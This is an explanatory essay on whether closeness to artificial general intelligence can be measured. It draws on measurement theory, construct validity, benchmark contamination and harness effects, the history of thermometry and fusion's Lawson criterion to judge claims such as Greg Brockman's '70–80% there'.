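# Can closeness to artificial general intelligence be measured, and when is a benchmark result evidence of progress towards it?

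## What a claim of closeness says, and what measuring it would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as widely capable as a human being, though people dispute the exact definition. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term became popular around the turn of the century among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. It remained a specialist term for years. Now company heads, researchers and forecasters say in public that AGI is near, that it is nearer than it was, or that we are some percentage of the way there. These are closeness claims, and many include a number. The number is a measurement only if it tracks some property and there is a test whose results depend on that property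 more than on other things.

In the spring of 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AGI already existed. Brockman said he was "basically like 70-80% there". *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) reported the answer on 2 April alongside a flat denial from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. It is not clear what Brockman's figure is a percentage of, because the interview contains four different ideas of being close.

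Closeness to AGI can mean how much today's systems look and act like what people have in mind. Brockman said that if he had seen the systems of 2026 five years earlier, he would have recognised them as what he and others were talking about. Closeness can also mean the share of the required abilities that a system already has, which is how most readers will interpret a percentage. Brockman called current AI superhuman at many tasks, such as writing code, but still unable to do some very basic ones. It can also mean how much research remains. He spoke of "line of sight" to AGI and thought that "maybe a little bit more" would be enough. Finally, it can mean how soon AGI will arrive, and Brockman's estimate was "within the next couple of years". He granted that where to draw the line was, for now, more a matter of feeling than of science.

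Different measures of closeness can give different results for the same system. A system that has nine of ten required abilities, but can't keep learning from its own experience, is 90% of the way there by share of abilities. By resemblance it is nearly there, since the gap may never show in a ten-minute conversation. But if nobody has a workable idea of how to supply the tenth ability, the remaining research may exceed all the research behind the other nine. The time left also depends on resources, since the same problem might take one year with ten thousand people and plenty of computers, and twenty years with a handful of people.

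*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten areas of ability. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% overall and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The overall score more than doubled with no measured progress on that problem.

Brockman and Marcus disagree largely about how to count what is missing. Both describe systems that do some very hard things but fail at some very easy ones. Brockman expects better models to fix the remaining failures. Marcus attributes the failures to the structure of large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, and says he has heard for 25 years that a little more data would fix them. Even if all their examples are accurate, they don't establish how much research is left.

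OpenAI's own charter treats closeness more precisely, as the probability of building AGI within a set time. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. If Brockman had said "the next couple of years" about a rival that met the charter's other conditions, that would have been roughly enough for the promise to apply.

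In April 2026 Brockman put progress towards AGI at 70–80% and mentioned a personal definition, which he sketched only loosely. In September, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that he attached no particular definition, test or threshold to this statement. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI made the remaining 20–30% of the progress in five months or Brockman changed his standard for AGI.

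### The target

How close AI is to AGI depends heavily on which definition of AGI is used. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet equates intelligence with the efficiency of learning new skills. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his puzzle tests, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Hendrycks and colleagues require an AI to at least match "a well-educated adult", both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at them.

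A company could in principle train a system separately, at vast expense, for thousands of occupations. If the system outperformed people in most of them, it would meet OpenAI's definition. But it might still need a thousand times more practice than a person to learn anything new, and then it would fail Chollet's. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence because developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can "buy" skill, which masks how well the system generalises. The well-educated adult is a different target. No such adult can do the work of a surgeon, a patent lawyer and a structural engineer, so a machine could match one and still be unable to do much of the economy's work. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise distinguish human-level AI, which their score concerns, from "economy-level" AI, and they do not offer the score as a direct predictor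 of automation.

The management researcher Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared a similar trio, with a performance scale from Google DeepMind in place of OpenAI's definition. He concluded: "These are not three estimates of one quantity. They are three quantities." Forecasts can differ by decades even when the targets are worded similarly. In an expert survey that he cites, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts predate the models of 2026, but the dates matter less here than the 69-year gap between two targets that most readers would take for the same one.

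Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI already arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. If generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, as he argues, then a single figure for closeness needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research who expected machines to go well past the human level, calls that level "an arbitrary point". Closeness to an arbitrary point can still be measured, since plenty of good scales include such points, but somebody has to fix the point and not change it afterward.

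### What kind of number a percentage is

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types according to which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact. These types are still the standard vocabulary. The everyday examples below come from *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, and the last column gives the kind of closeness claim that needs each scale.

| Scale | What has meaning | Harmless changes to the numbers | Everyday example | Closeness claim |
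|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any relabelling | numbers on players | "this system is AGI, that one is not" |
| Ordinal | order as well | any that keep the order | hardness of minerals | "closer than before" |
| Interval | differences as well | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius | "this year's step was bigger than last year's" |
| Ratio | ratios as well | multiplying by a positive number | length | "twice as far along" |

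Temperature is the usual illustration of the last step. If it was 45°F yesterday and is 90°F today, today seems twice as warm. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 7.2° and 32.2°, so today seems more than four times as warm. The ratios differ because both scales set their zero by convention, and ratios are meaningful only on a scale whose zero is not arbitrary. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* explains that a comparison is of little use to science if its truth depends on the choice of scale.

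The Stevens table lists raw test scores under ordinal scales. Suppose three successive models score 30, 50 and 65 on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The first step is 20 points and the second is 15, so progress seems to be slowing. But if only the order of the scores has meaning, their squares (900, 2,500 and 4,225) would serve just as well, and then the second step is larger, at 1,725 points against 1,600. Anyone who claims that progress is slowing or speeding up first has to show that a point near the bottom of the scale is worth as much as a point near the top.

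"Halfway to AGI" asks for more than order, though not quite for a natural zero. It needs a starting point z, an end point e, and meaningful differences in between, so that a system at x has covered the fraction

f = (x − z) / (e − z).

Fractions of this kind don't depend on the units used. Water at 50°C is halfway from freezing to boiling, and it still is when the temperature is given as 122°F. But someone who says "70–80% there" has to choose both ends of the scale. The end point is a definition of AGI. The starting point gets much less attention, though 0% could be a rock, a pocket calculator, or the best AI system of some chosen year, and each choice gives a different percentage for the same machine.

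Closeness as resemblance is ordinal at best. People can often say which of two systems is more like a human mind, but rarely by how much. Even the order can fail when one system is better at mathematics and the other at remembering. The share of abilities a system has can be measured on a ratio scale, because it is a count, but people must first agree on a list and decide how much weight each ability gets. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten areas 10%, to favour breadth. If they doubled the weight of long-term memory storage, GPT-5's overall score would fall from 57% to 52%, because it scored zero in that area.

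The research still needed to reach AGI has no unit of measurement. According to Euclid, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, one magnitude measures another when the first fits into the second a whole number of times. There is no standard discovery that could serve as such a unit for research. Research managers do estimate the work remaining in familiar kinds of projects, but they base those estimates on finished projects, and nobody has finished this one. Time can be measured in years from the present, but the date of AGI's arrival is unknown. A statement about the time left is therefore a forecast, which can be checked only afterwards and only if the forecaster said beforehand what would count as arrival.

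### Tests for things nobody can see

Long before AI researchers, psychologists had to test for properties, such as anxiety and intelligence, that can't be measured directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* addressed how to validate a test when there is no accepted measure of the property outside the test. They treated such a property as a construct, which a theory posits and which gets its meaning from the relations the theory predicts between it and other things, some of them observable. Validating the test means checking those predictions. If the theory predicts that anxious people do worse under threat of failure, but people who score high on an anxiety test do no worse, then something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment, and the result alone doesn't show which.

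Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Theorists still disagree about whether it is a property of the test or of the interpretation of its scores. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 445 language model benchmarks, with 29 expert reviewers. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. Construct validity concerns the inference from performance on the task to the phenomenon, and psychologists have several ways of testing that inference.

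Content validity is the extent to which the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. School word problems, for instance, do not cover all of mathematics, because they contain no proofs. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example, a mathematics exam for pupils without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

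Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. If a model does well on one test of mathematical reasoning and poorly on three others, at least one of the four is measuring something else. Discriminant validity means that scores do not vary with properties the test is not meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require answers in a particular format, so a model that reasons well but gets the format wrong receives a lower reasoning score. The same problem arises when a reasoning test implicitly requires factual knowledge. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such secondary skills separately and adjusting for them.

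Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test. Employers, for example, can compare job applicants' test scores with their later work. The comparison is harder for AGI because there is no agreed set of artificial systems that have it. A benchmark can still have criterion validity for something narrower, such as success at bookkeeping, but that leaves open how the narrower ability relates to AGI.

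Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the benchmark articles they reviewed defined the phenomenon being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The sample ends in 2024, and practice may have improved since.

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same test-taker the same score on another day or with an equivalent set of questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small changes in the phrasing of a question can change the answer, so one run of a benchmark gives only one of many possible scores. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. Low reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything else. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any outside outcome cannot exceed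 the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.64 cannot have a correlation above 0.8 with any outcome. High reliability doesn't guarantee that a score is accurate, because a test can be consistently wrong, like a clock set ten minutes fast.

Then there is the matter of people and machines sitting the same test. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same property in the same way in different groups. In symbols, with X for the score, θ for the level of the property and g for the group,

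P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ).

Test-takers of equal ability should be equally likely to get any given score, whatever group they belong to. An arithmetic problem about baseball averages breaks this rule, because pupils who have never seen the game will tend to do worse than pupils who have seen it and are equally good at arithmetic.

Mitchell's complaint about giving AI systems the bar exam is of this kind. She told Scientific American that a machine's score need not mean it can go out and do what a person with a similar score could do. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an exam that tests a few abilities can indicate many more. Examiners rely on this without thinking when they ask a question in only one phrasing, since a person who can answer it in one phrasing can answer it in five. Whether a language model can do the same is an open question. By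 Brockman's own description, current AI is superhuman at some tasks and struggles with basic ones, so its abilities do not predict one another as ours do.

There are two ways to respond. One is to design for invariance, as ARC Prize tries to do by restricting its puzzles to knowledge that people have at birth or pick up very early, so that extra knowledge helps neither people nor machines. The other is to use data from machines alone and check that higher-scoring systems do better at something outside the test. This can show that one model is ahead of another, but it can't place the human end point on the scale, and all three definitions of AGI compare machines with humans. OpenAI's definition is the least affected by this problem, because a buyer can compare two finished pieces of work without a theory of the minds that produced them.

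### How much a result counts for

Suppose a model passes a test. How far should that move anyone towards believing that it has the ability in question? The standard answer is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

LR = P(result | hypothesis true) / P(result | hypothesis false).

If a model with general reasoning ability would pass with probability 0.9 and a model without it with probability 0.3, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3.

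By Bayes' rule, the odds after the result are the odds before it times the ratio. Someone who began at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) goes to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, which takes the same person down to about 3%. On these figures, a failure would be stronger evidence than a pass, but headlines tend to report passes.

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence, however hard the test looks. The denominator, the chance of a pass without the ability, is therefore often the figure to argue about. It depends on what else could produce a pass, and someone has to specify those other causes before calculating the ratio.

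The most familiar of these other routes is contamination, where a model's training data includes test items or close variants of them. In the example, contamination might raise the chance of passing without general reasoning from 0.3 to 0.85, which would reduce the ratio from 3 to just under 1.1. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old material makes contamination more likely, and 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed took items from human exams or other existing sources. Removing exact copies may not be enough. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, the reasoning of leading systems remained tied to what their knowledge covered, which led to new forms of contamination. A model that has learned the patterns of a family of puzzles may do well on items that are technically new.

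Whether having seen similar tasks counts against the model depends on the definition of AGI. It hardly matters under OpenAI's definition, since an accountant who has seen ten thousand similar tax returns is still a good accountant, but it invalidates the result under Chollet's.

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. If a modest model and a far stronger one both score about 98%, that score is nearly as probable under either hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The remaining two percentage points may have more to do with errors in the answer key than with ability. A score near the benchmark's ceiling therefore can't show whether AGI requires about that level of ability or far more.

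The harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. The AGI Society gives an example from the tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

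Both figures are valid. A person solving a puzzle keeps their train of thought between moves, so it may seem odd to deny a machine the same, and Brockman had told Kantrowitz in the spring that "it's no longer just about the model. It's about the harness." But a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' knowledge of the task, and the score then partly reflects that knowledge. A claim of closeness therefore has to name the system it is about, including the software around the model. If one company's model is run in its own harness and a rival's in the standard one, the comparison is of the harnesses as much as the models.

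## Temperature and fusion energy: two yardsticks from physics

Temperature, like intelligence, cannot be observed directly. A liquid thermometer shows only the length of a column of liquid, and converting that length into a temperature requires knowing how the liquid expands as it warms. Testing whether the column grows evenly with temperature requires a thermometer that has already been checked, and the first people to try had none.

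The philosopher of science Hasok Chang described the way out of this circle in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, lays out the circle in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We can't observe X, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). But we can't test that law without already knowing the values of X.

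This was a practical problem. Instrument makers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, then divided the space between them into equal degrees. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. The three agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers calibrated them at those points.

### How thermometry got out of the circle

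Even the two end marks took a long time to settle. Thermoscopes, dating from the late sixteenth century, showed that one thing was warmer than another but not by how much. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". People proposed many fixed points, meaning phenomena that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's list includes a candle flame, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a still hand can bear.

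Boiling water was a better choice, though Chang (2007) argues in *The Myth of the Boiling Point* that its temperature is not fixed. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled more than a degree hotter in a glass vessel than in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, according to the University of Cambridge's *DeLuc boiling*. Chang repeated these experiments and confirmed most of the results.

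In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on the matter, which included De Luc and the physicist Henry Cavendish and recommended a standard air pressure. Cavendish also preferred to hang the thermometer in the steam, which stayed close to 100°C even when the water below was hotter. A century later John Aitken found that the steam's temperature is steady only because ordinary air contains dust. Without dust, steam can cool well below its usual condensing temperature without condensing. So both versions of the upper fixed point depended on impurities, and people used thermometers successfully for generations before anyone knew that.

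Without a thermometer, people could use a thermoscope to check whether a point was fixed. If its liquid stops at the same mark every time, the point is fixed as far as that instrument can show. People trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly matched their sense of touch. But if you warm one hand, chill the other and put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermoscope gives one reading. People thus came to correct their sense of touch with an instrument they had first judged by touch. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage builds on the one before and may also correct it.

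To test the degrees between freezing and boiling, De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water and calculated the temperature each mixture should have. On a scale with 80 degrees between the two points, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 with alcohol and 19.2 with water. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this, and that establishing it would require an accurate thermometer.

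In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, which he called comparability. It required all thermometers of the same type to agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in crystal glass read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Two thermometers that held air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air.

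His test needs almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time, but passing it doesn't prove much. A batch of identical water thermometers could agree with one another and all read 5 where mercury reads 25. Agreement between different kinds of instrument is better evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, for example, measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, while his critics preferred several other methods. According to NYU's notes, each of those methods was as poorly established as his, but they agreed with one another and not with his.

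A definition that did not depend on any particular substance came only with William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In his version of 1854, the ratio of two temperatures is the ratio of the heat H that a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁ / T₂ = H₁ / H₂.

Nobody can build a perfect engine, but Thomson and James Joule calculated how far an air thermometer strays from the new scale by measuring how real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening. Between 0 and 100°C the error was at most about 0.04 degrees, and at 300°C it was about 0.4. The calculation used air-thermometer readings, so it was still circular. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier addressed this by correcting the thermometer, recalculating the correction with the corrected thermometer, and repeating the process. According to NYU's notes, this works only if the corrections keep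 shrinking for every gas.

### Whether a measure can come before its theory

Regnault's air thermometer was accurate to within half a degree up to 300°C, and he chose it before Thomson had a theory that defined what "accurate" meant. This is a strong argument for measuring first and understanding later. The physicist Ernst Mach drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard fluid, so the choice is a convention. Tal (2013) replies in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that the choice of air was based on detailed experiments about which instruments gave reproducible results. Like Chang and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, he thinks that "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" can't be answered separately,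 and that scientists refine the two answers together.

There was some theory early on, though. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that people could tell a thermometer from a thermoscope only because of the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that in physics the law usually comes before the measurement. When Dalton proposed that elements combine in whole-number proportions, some of the best measurements contradicted him, and chemists improved their technique by assuming he was right. Temperature therefore shows that a measure can precede the finished theory of what it measures, but not that it can do without any theory.

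A defender of today's AI tests could argue from this history that benchmarks are like thermoscopes, crude but good enough to start the process of correction. Sherry thinks temperature is a good model for measuring mental attributes. Tal doubts that repeated correction would work as well for psychological questionnaires, partly because what counts as well-being, for example, is also an ethical question.

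A further difficulty is that definitions of AGI can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers differ in the size of a degree, but apart from water near freezing, they give the same answer about which of two baths is hotter. OpenAI's definition puts a system with many trained skills ahead of a fast learner with few, while Chollet's reverses the order. More careful testing would make both rankings more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

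Measuring temperature also doesn't involve a goal, so fusion energy is the better comparison for measuring distance to one.

### The Lawson condition

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, and hot fuel loses heat quickly. In 1955, when no machine was close to useful fusion, the British researcher J. D. Lawson worked out what a useful one would have to achieve. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) go through the derivation, which mostly involves adding up heat gained and lost, in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*.

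The easiest fuel to fuse is an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV). A neutron carries 14.1 MeV out of the fuel. A helium nucleus gets the other 3.5 MeV, about a fifth of the total, and can stay in the fuel and heat it because it has an electric charge.

Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, half of each kind, and T their temperature. The number of possible pairs grows as (n/2) × (n/2). If R is the rate at which such pairs react at temperature T, and E is the energy per reaction, the fusion power per cubic metre is

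F = n²RE / 4.

One fifth of the fusion power, F, heats the fuel, and the rest of the heating comes from outside. The energy gain, Q, is F divided by this outside heating, so the outside heating is F/Q.

Heat leaves in two ways. Electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, at a rate of Cn²√T, where C is a known constant. Heat also leaks out. The fuel holds thermal energy of 3nT per cubic metre, and the energy confinement time τ is the time in which that much energy would leak away, so the leak is 3nT/τ. For the temperature to hold steady, gains must equal losses:

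F/5 + F/Q = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ.

Putting in the expression for F, dividing by n² and rearranging gives

nτ = 3T / [(1/5 + 1/Q) × RE/4 − C√T].

Since R depends only on temperature, so does the right-hand side once Q is fixed. Density and confinement time appear only as a product, so a thin plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas that the fuel becomes) can do as well as a dense one if it keeps its heat for longer. If Q is infinite, the term 1/Q vanishes and the fuel keeps itself hot without outside heating, which is called ignition. Below about 4.3 thousand electronvolts (keV), or 50 million degrees, radiation alone removes more heat than the helium nuclei supply, so ignition is impossible at any density.

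Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ. Physicists who confine plasma with magnets like it because nT is proportional to the pressure their magnets have to hold. In the ideal case, fusion power equals the heating that the fuel absorbs (Q = 1) at a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV s/m³, and ignition requires at least 2.9 × 10²¹. Both minimums occur at 14 keV. The British machine ZETA reached 9 × 10¹⁴ in 1957, so fusion researchers knew early on that they were short of ignition by a factor of about three million.

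### Results from 1969 to 2025

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) updates Wurzel and Hsu's earlier collection of published results from dozens of experiments. The table gives a selection. Here Q is the fusion output divided by the heating that enters the vacuum vessel or, for lasers, the energy that hits the target. T-3, TFTR, JT-60U and JET are tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnetic fields. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California instead crushes a pellet of fuel with lasers, and the pellet's own inertia holds it together for about a ten-billionth of a second. The two approaches define the time in the triple product differently, so the figures are best compared within each approach.

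| Experiment | Date | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| TFTR, United States | February 1995 | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JT-60U, Japan | 1996 | 45 | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | – |
| JET, Britain | October 1997 | 28 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| JET | December 2021 | 11 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.38 |
| NIF | August 2017 | 4.5 | 1.7 × 10²² | 0.03 |
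| NIF | August 2021 | 10.9 | 1.6 × 10²² | 0.69 |
| NIF | December 2022 | – | – | 1.5 |
| NIF | April 2025 | – | – | 4.13 |

From T-3 to the TFTR record, the tokamaks' triple product grew about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling about every 20 months. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since. Extending the trend in 1995 would have put the level planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, at about 2000. The 2025 update puts that result in 2039, after further delays.

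Physicists kept learning during the thirty years when the record triple product stayed flat. JET's campaigns of 2021 and 2023 aimed at long pulses and at preparing for ITER, not at a record triple product, and they set records for total energy released, 59 and then 69 megajoules. Nobody had finished building a tokamak designed to reach a much higher triple product. The power balance shows how much improvement is still needed, but the speed of progress depends on money, construction and what laboratories choose to work on.

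NIF's results kept improving after those from tokamaks had stalled. In December 2022, a NIF shot became the first controlled experiment to release more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. By April 2025, eight shots had done this, and the best had released 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser energy.

The table also has two cases where a higher triple product came with a lower energy gain. TFTR holds the tokamak record for the triple product, but JET achieved four times TFTR's gain with a lower triple product. TFTR's plasma was hotter than it needed to be, which raises the triple product without a matching rise in fusion. At NIF, the 2017 shot had a slightly higher triple product than the August 2021 shot but less than a twentieth of its gain. Once the fuel starts to burn by itself, the pellet flies apart sooner, so the confinement time falls as the gain rises.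 For this reason, Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting NIF's triple product after August 2021 and use Q alone. They also warn readers to examine closely the temperature behind any triple product, because extra density or confinement time can't make up for fuel that is too cold.

Even here, a percentage would depend on the choice of measure and scale. The TFTR record is 27% of the ideal minimum for ignition. On a logarithmic scale, which physicists usually use to plot these results, it is 89% of the way from T-3 to that minimum. Measured by Q, it was 16% of the way to breakeven. The same physics underlies all three figures, and anyone who knows it can convert between them or explain why they differ.

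### What the yardstick leaves out

A power plant would need a Q far above 1. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a Q of about 100 with lasers and about 20 with magnets. They assume that a laser plant would turn about 10% of its electricity into laser light and about 40% of its heat back into electricity. At NIF's record gain, 100 units of electricity would make 10 units of laser light, which would lead to about 51 units of heat. That heat would yield about 21 units of electricity, so the plant would lose about four fifths of the electricity it used.

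Wurzel and Hsu call the Lawson criterion "only one of many equally important factors" in judging whether a fusion concept will ever become a commercial power source. The others include cost and public acceptance, which depend on factors such as materials, maintenance, safety and regulation. Most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower measured performance than tokamaks or lasers because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier to build. The design closest to the Lawson criterion, as measured by the triple product, may therefore not be the first to supply electricity.

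### What fusion has that a measure of AGI would need

Fusion researchers defined their end point before they reached it. "Ignition" had several meanings in laser fusion until a 1997 National Academies review settled on one, fusion energy greater than laser energy. The shot of August 2021 fell short by that definition because its fusion energy was only 0.69 times the laser energy, even though its fuel had begun to burn by itself. A measure of closeness to AGI would need a similar threshold, one that an impressive system can fall short of by a known amount.

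Fusion researchers also have a theory, the power balance, that links what they measure to the end point. Without it, a laboratory could still have reported records for density, temperature and confinement time, but nobody would have known whether doubling one made up for halving another. Tests of separate mental abilities are in roughly that position. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally, and no equation shows how much mathematical ability makes up for missing memory, or whether memory, like temperature in a plasma, cannot be replaced at all.

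Laboratories also agree on what each quantity means, or at least on how to convert one version into another. JET and TFTR calculated confinement time differently while the plasma was still heating up, so Wurzel and Hsu put both on a common footing. They also caution that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its triple product by using pulse length in place of energy confinement time. They take all the values for a result from a single shot, or from repeated shots that closely match, so the highest temperature from one experiment can't be combined with the highest density from another. Under the same rule, a company could not claim to be near AGI by combining one model's best score in mathematics with another's in memory, or by combining scores that a single model got in different harnesses.

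## The argument that AGI has no measurable distance

In 1957 fusion researchers could calculate that they were short of ignition by a factor of about three million, because they knew from the Lawson condition what ignition required. Some critics of AI hold that nobody can make even a rough estimate of this kind for AGI. If they are right, saying that AGI is "closer than before" is as meaningless as saying that we are "70–80% there".

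The oldest version of this argument dates from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on early successes, as if a good first step guaranteed a last one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's name for this mistake, the first-step fallacy. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the belief that all work on AI so far lies on "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. By 2012 Hubert Dreyfus saw no reason to think that AI was possible at all, in which case it made no sense to speak of incremental progress towards it.

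Other critics have added to the case, and in full it has four premises:

1. The term "AGI" does not pick out a definite goal.
2. Nobody knows whether anyone can reach the goal.
3. Nobody has a theory of general intelligence, so nobody can say what is still missing.
4. Success at one task is no evidence of progress on the rest.

Few critics hold all four. The physicist David Deutsch, for one, is certain that AGI is possible.

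### Whether there is a goal, and whether it has to be reachable

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) write that the term lacks a precise meaning and "does not refer to any particular imminent technology". They think definitions of it mostly serve the financial interests of whoever offers them. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is trying to build AGI, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit.

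This is a good objection to anyone who says AGI is close but won't define it. It has less force against people who commit to a definition. The profit target is a strange definition of intelligence, but a company's accounts would show how far it is from the target. Hanna and Bender's larger complaint is political. They say talk of AGI helps companies attract public money and avoid accountability, which could be true even if the term were well defined.

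A goal can be unreachable and still be a measurable distance away, so Dreyfus's doubt about whether AI is possible matters less for measurement than it seems to. Physicists have cooled matter to within a billionth of a degree of absolute zero. Thermodynamics rules out ever reaching it, but physicists can tell that each record is closer than the last because their temperature scale extends to absolute zero. The doubt does matter for forecasts, because anyone who predicts AGI within a couple of years needs some reason to think it is possible.

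### Deutsch's missing theory

Deutsch has such a reason, but he also argued, in an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School (2012), that work on AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. The laws of physics, he argued, allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object. Brains are physical objects, so some program would be an AGI. People differ from apes and existing software because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Nobody knows how they do it. Until somebody does, Deutsch thinks, programmers can't specify what they are trying to build, and a better chess program or chatbot isn't progress towards it.

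On this view, a system can't be partly an AGI, so the only distance left is the number of missing ideas. Deutsch finds it plausible that only one is missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasons that humans have the ability and chimpanzees don't, so the information needed for it must fit into the small differences between their DNA. But a field that lacks one idea could be a month or a century from success, and its test scores might be the same in either case.

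Ben Goertzel, who was working on an AGI system, replied in 2012 that philosophy was not the obstacle. He blamed weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of getting many components to work together. Hardware and funding are easy to measure, and AI companies now have vastly more of both. Progress in getting components to work together is harder to measure. If general intelligence appears only when all the parts interact, a system with most of them may do hardly better on tests than a system with a few.

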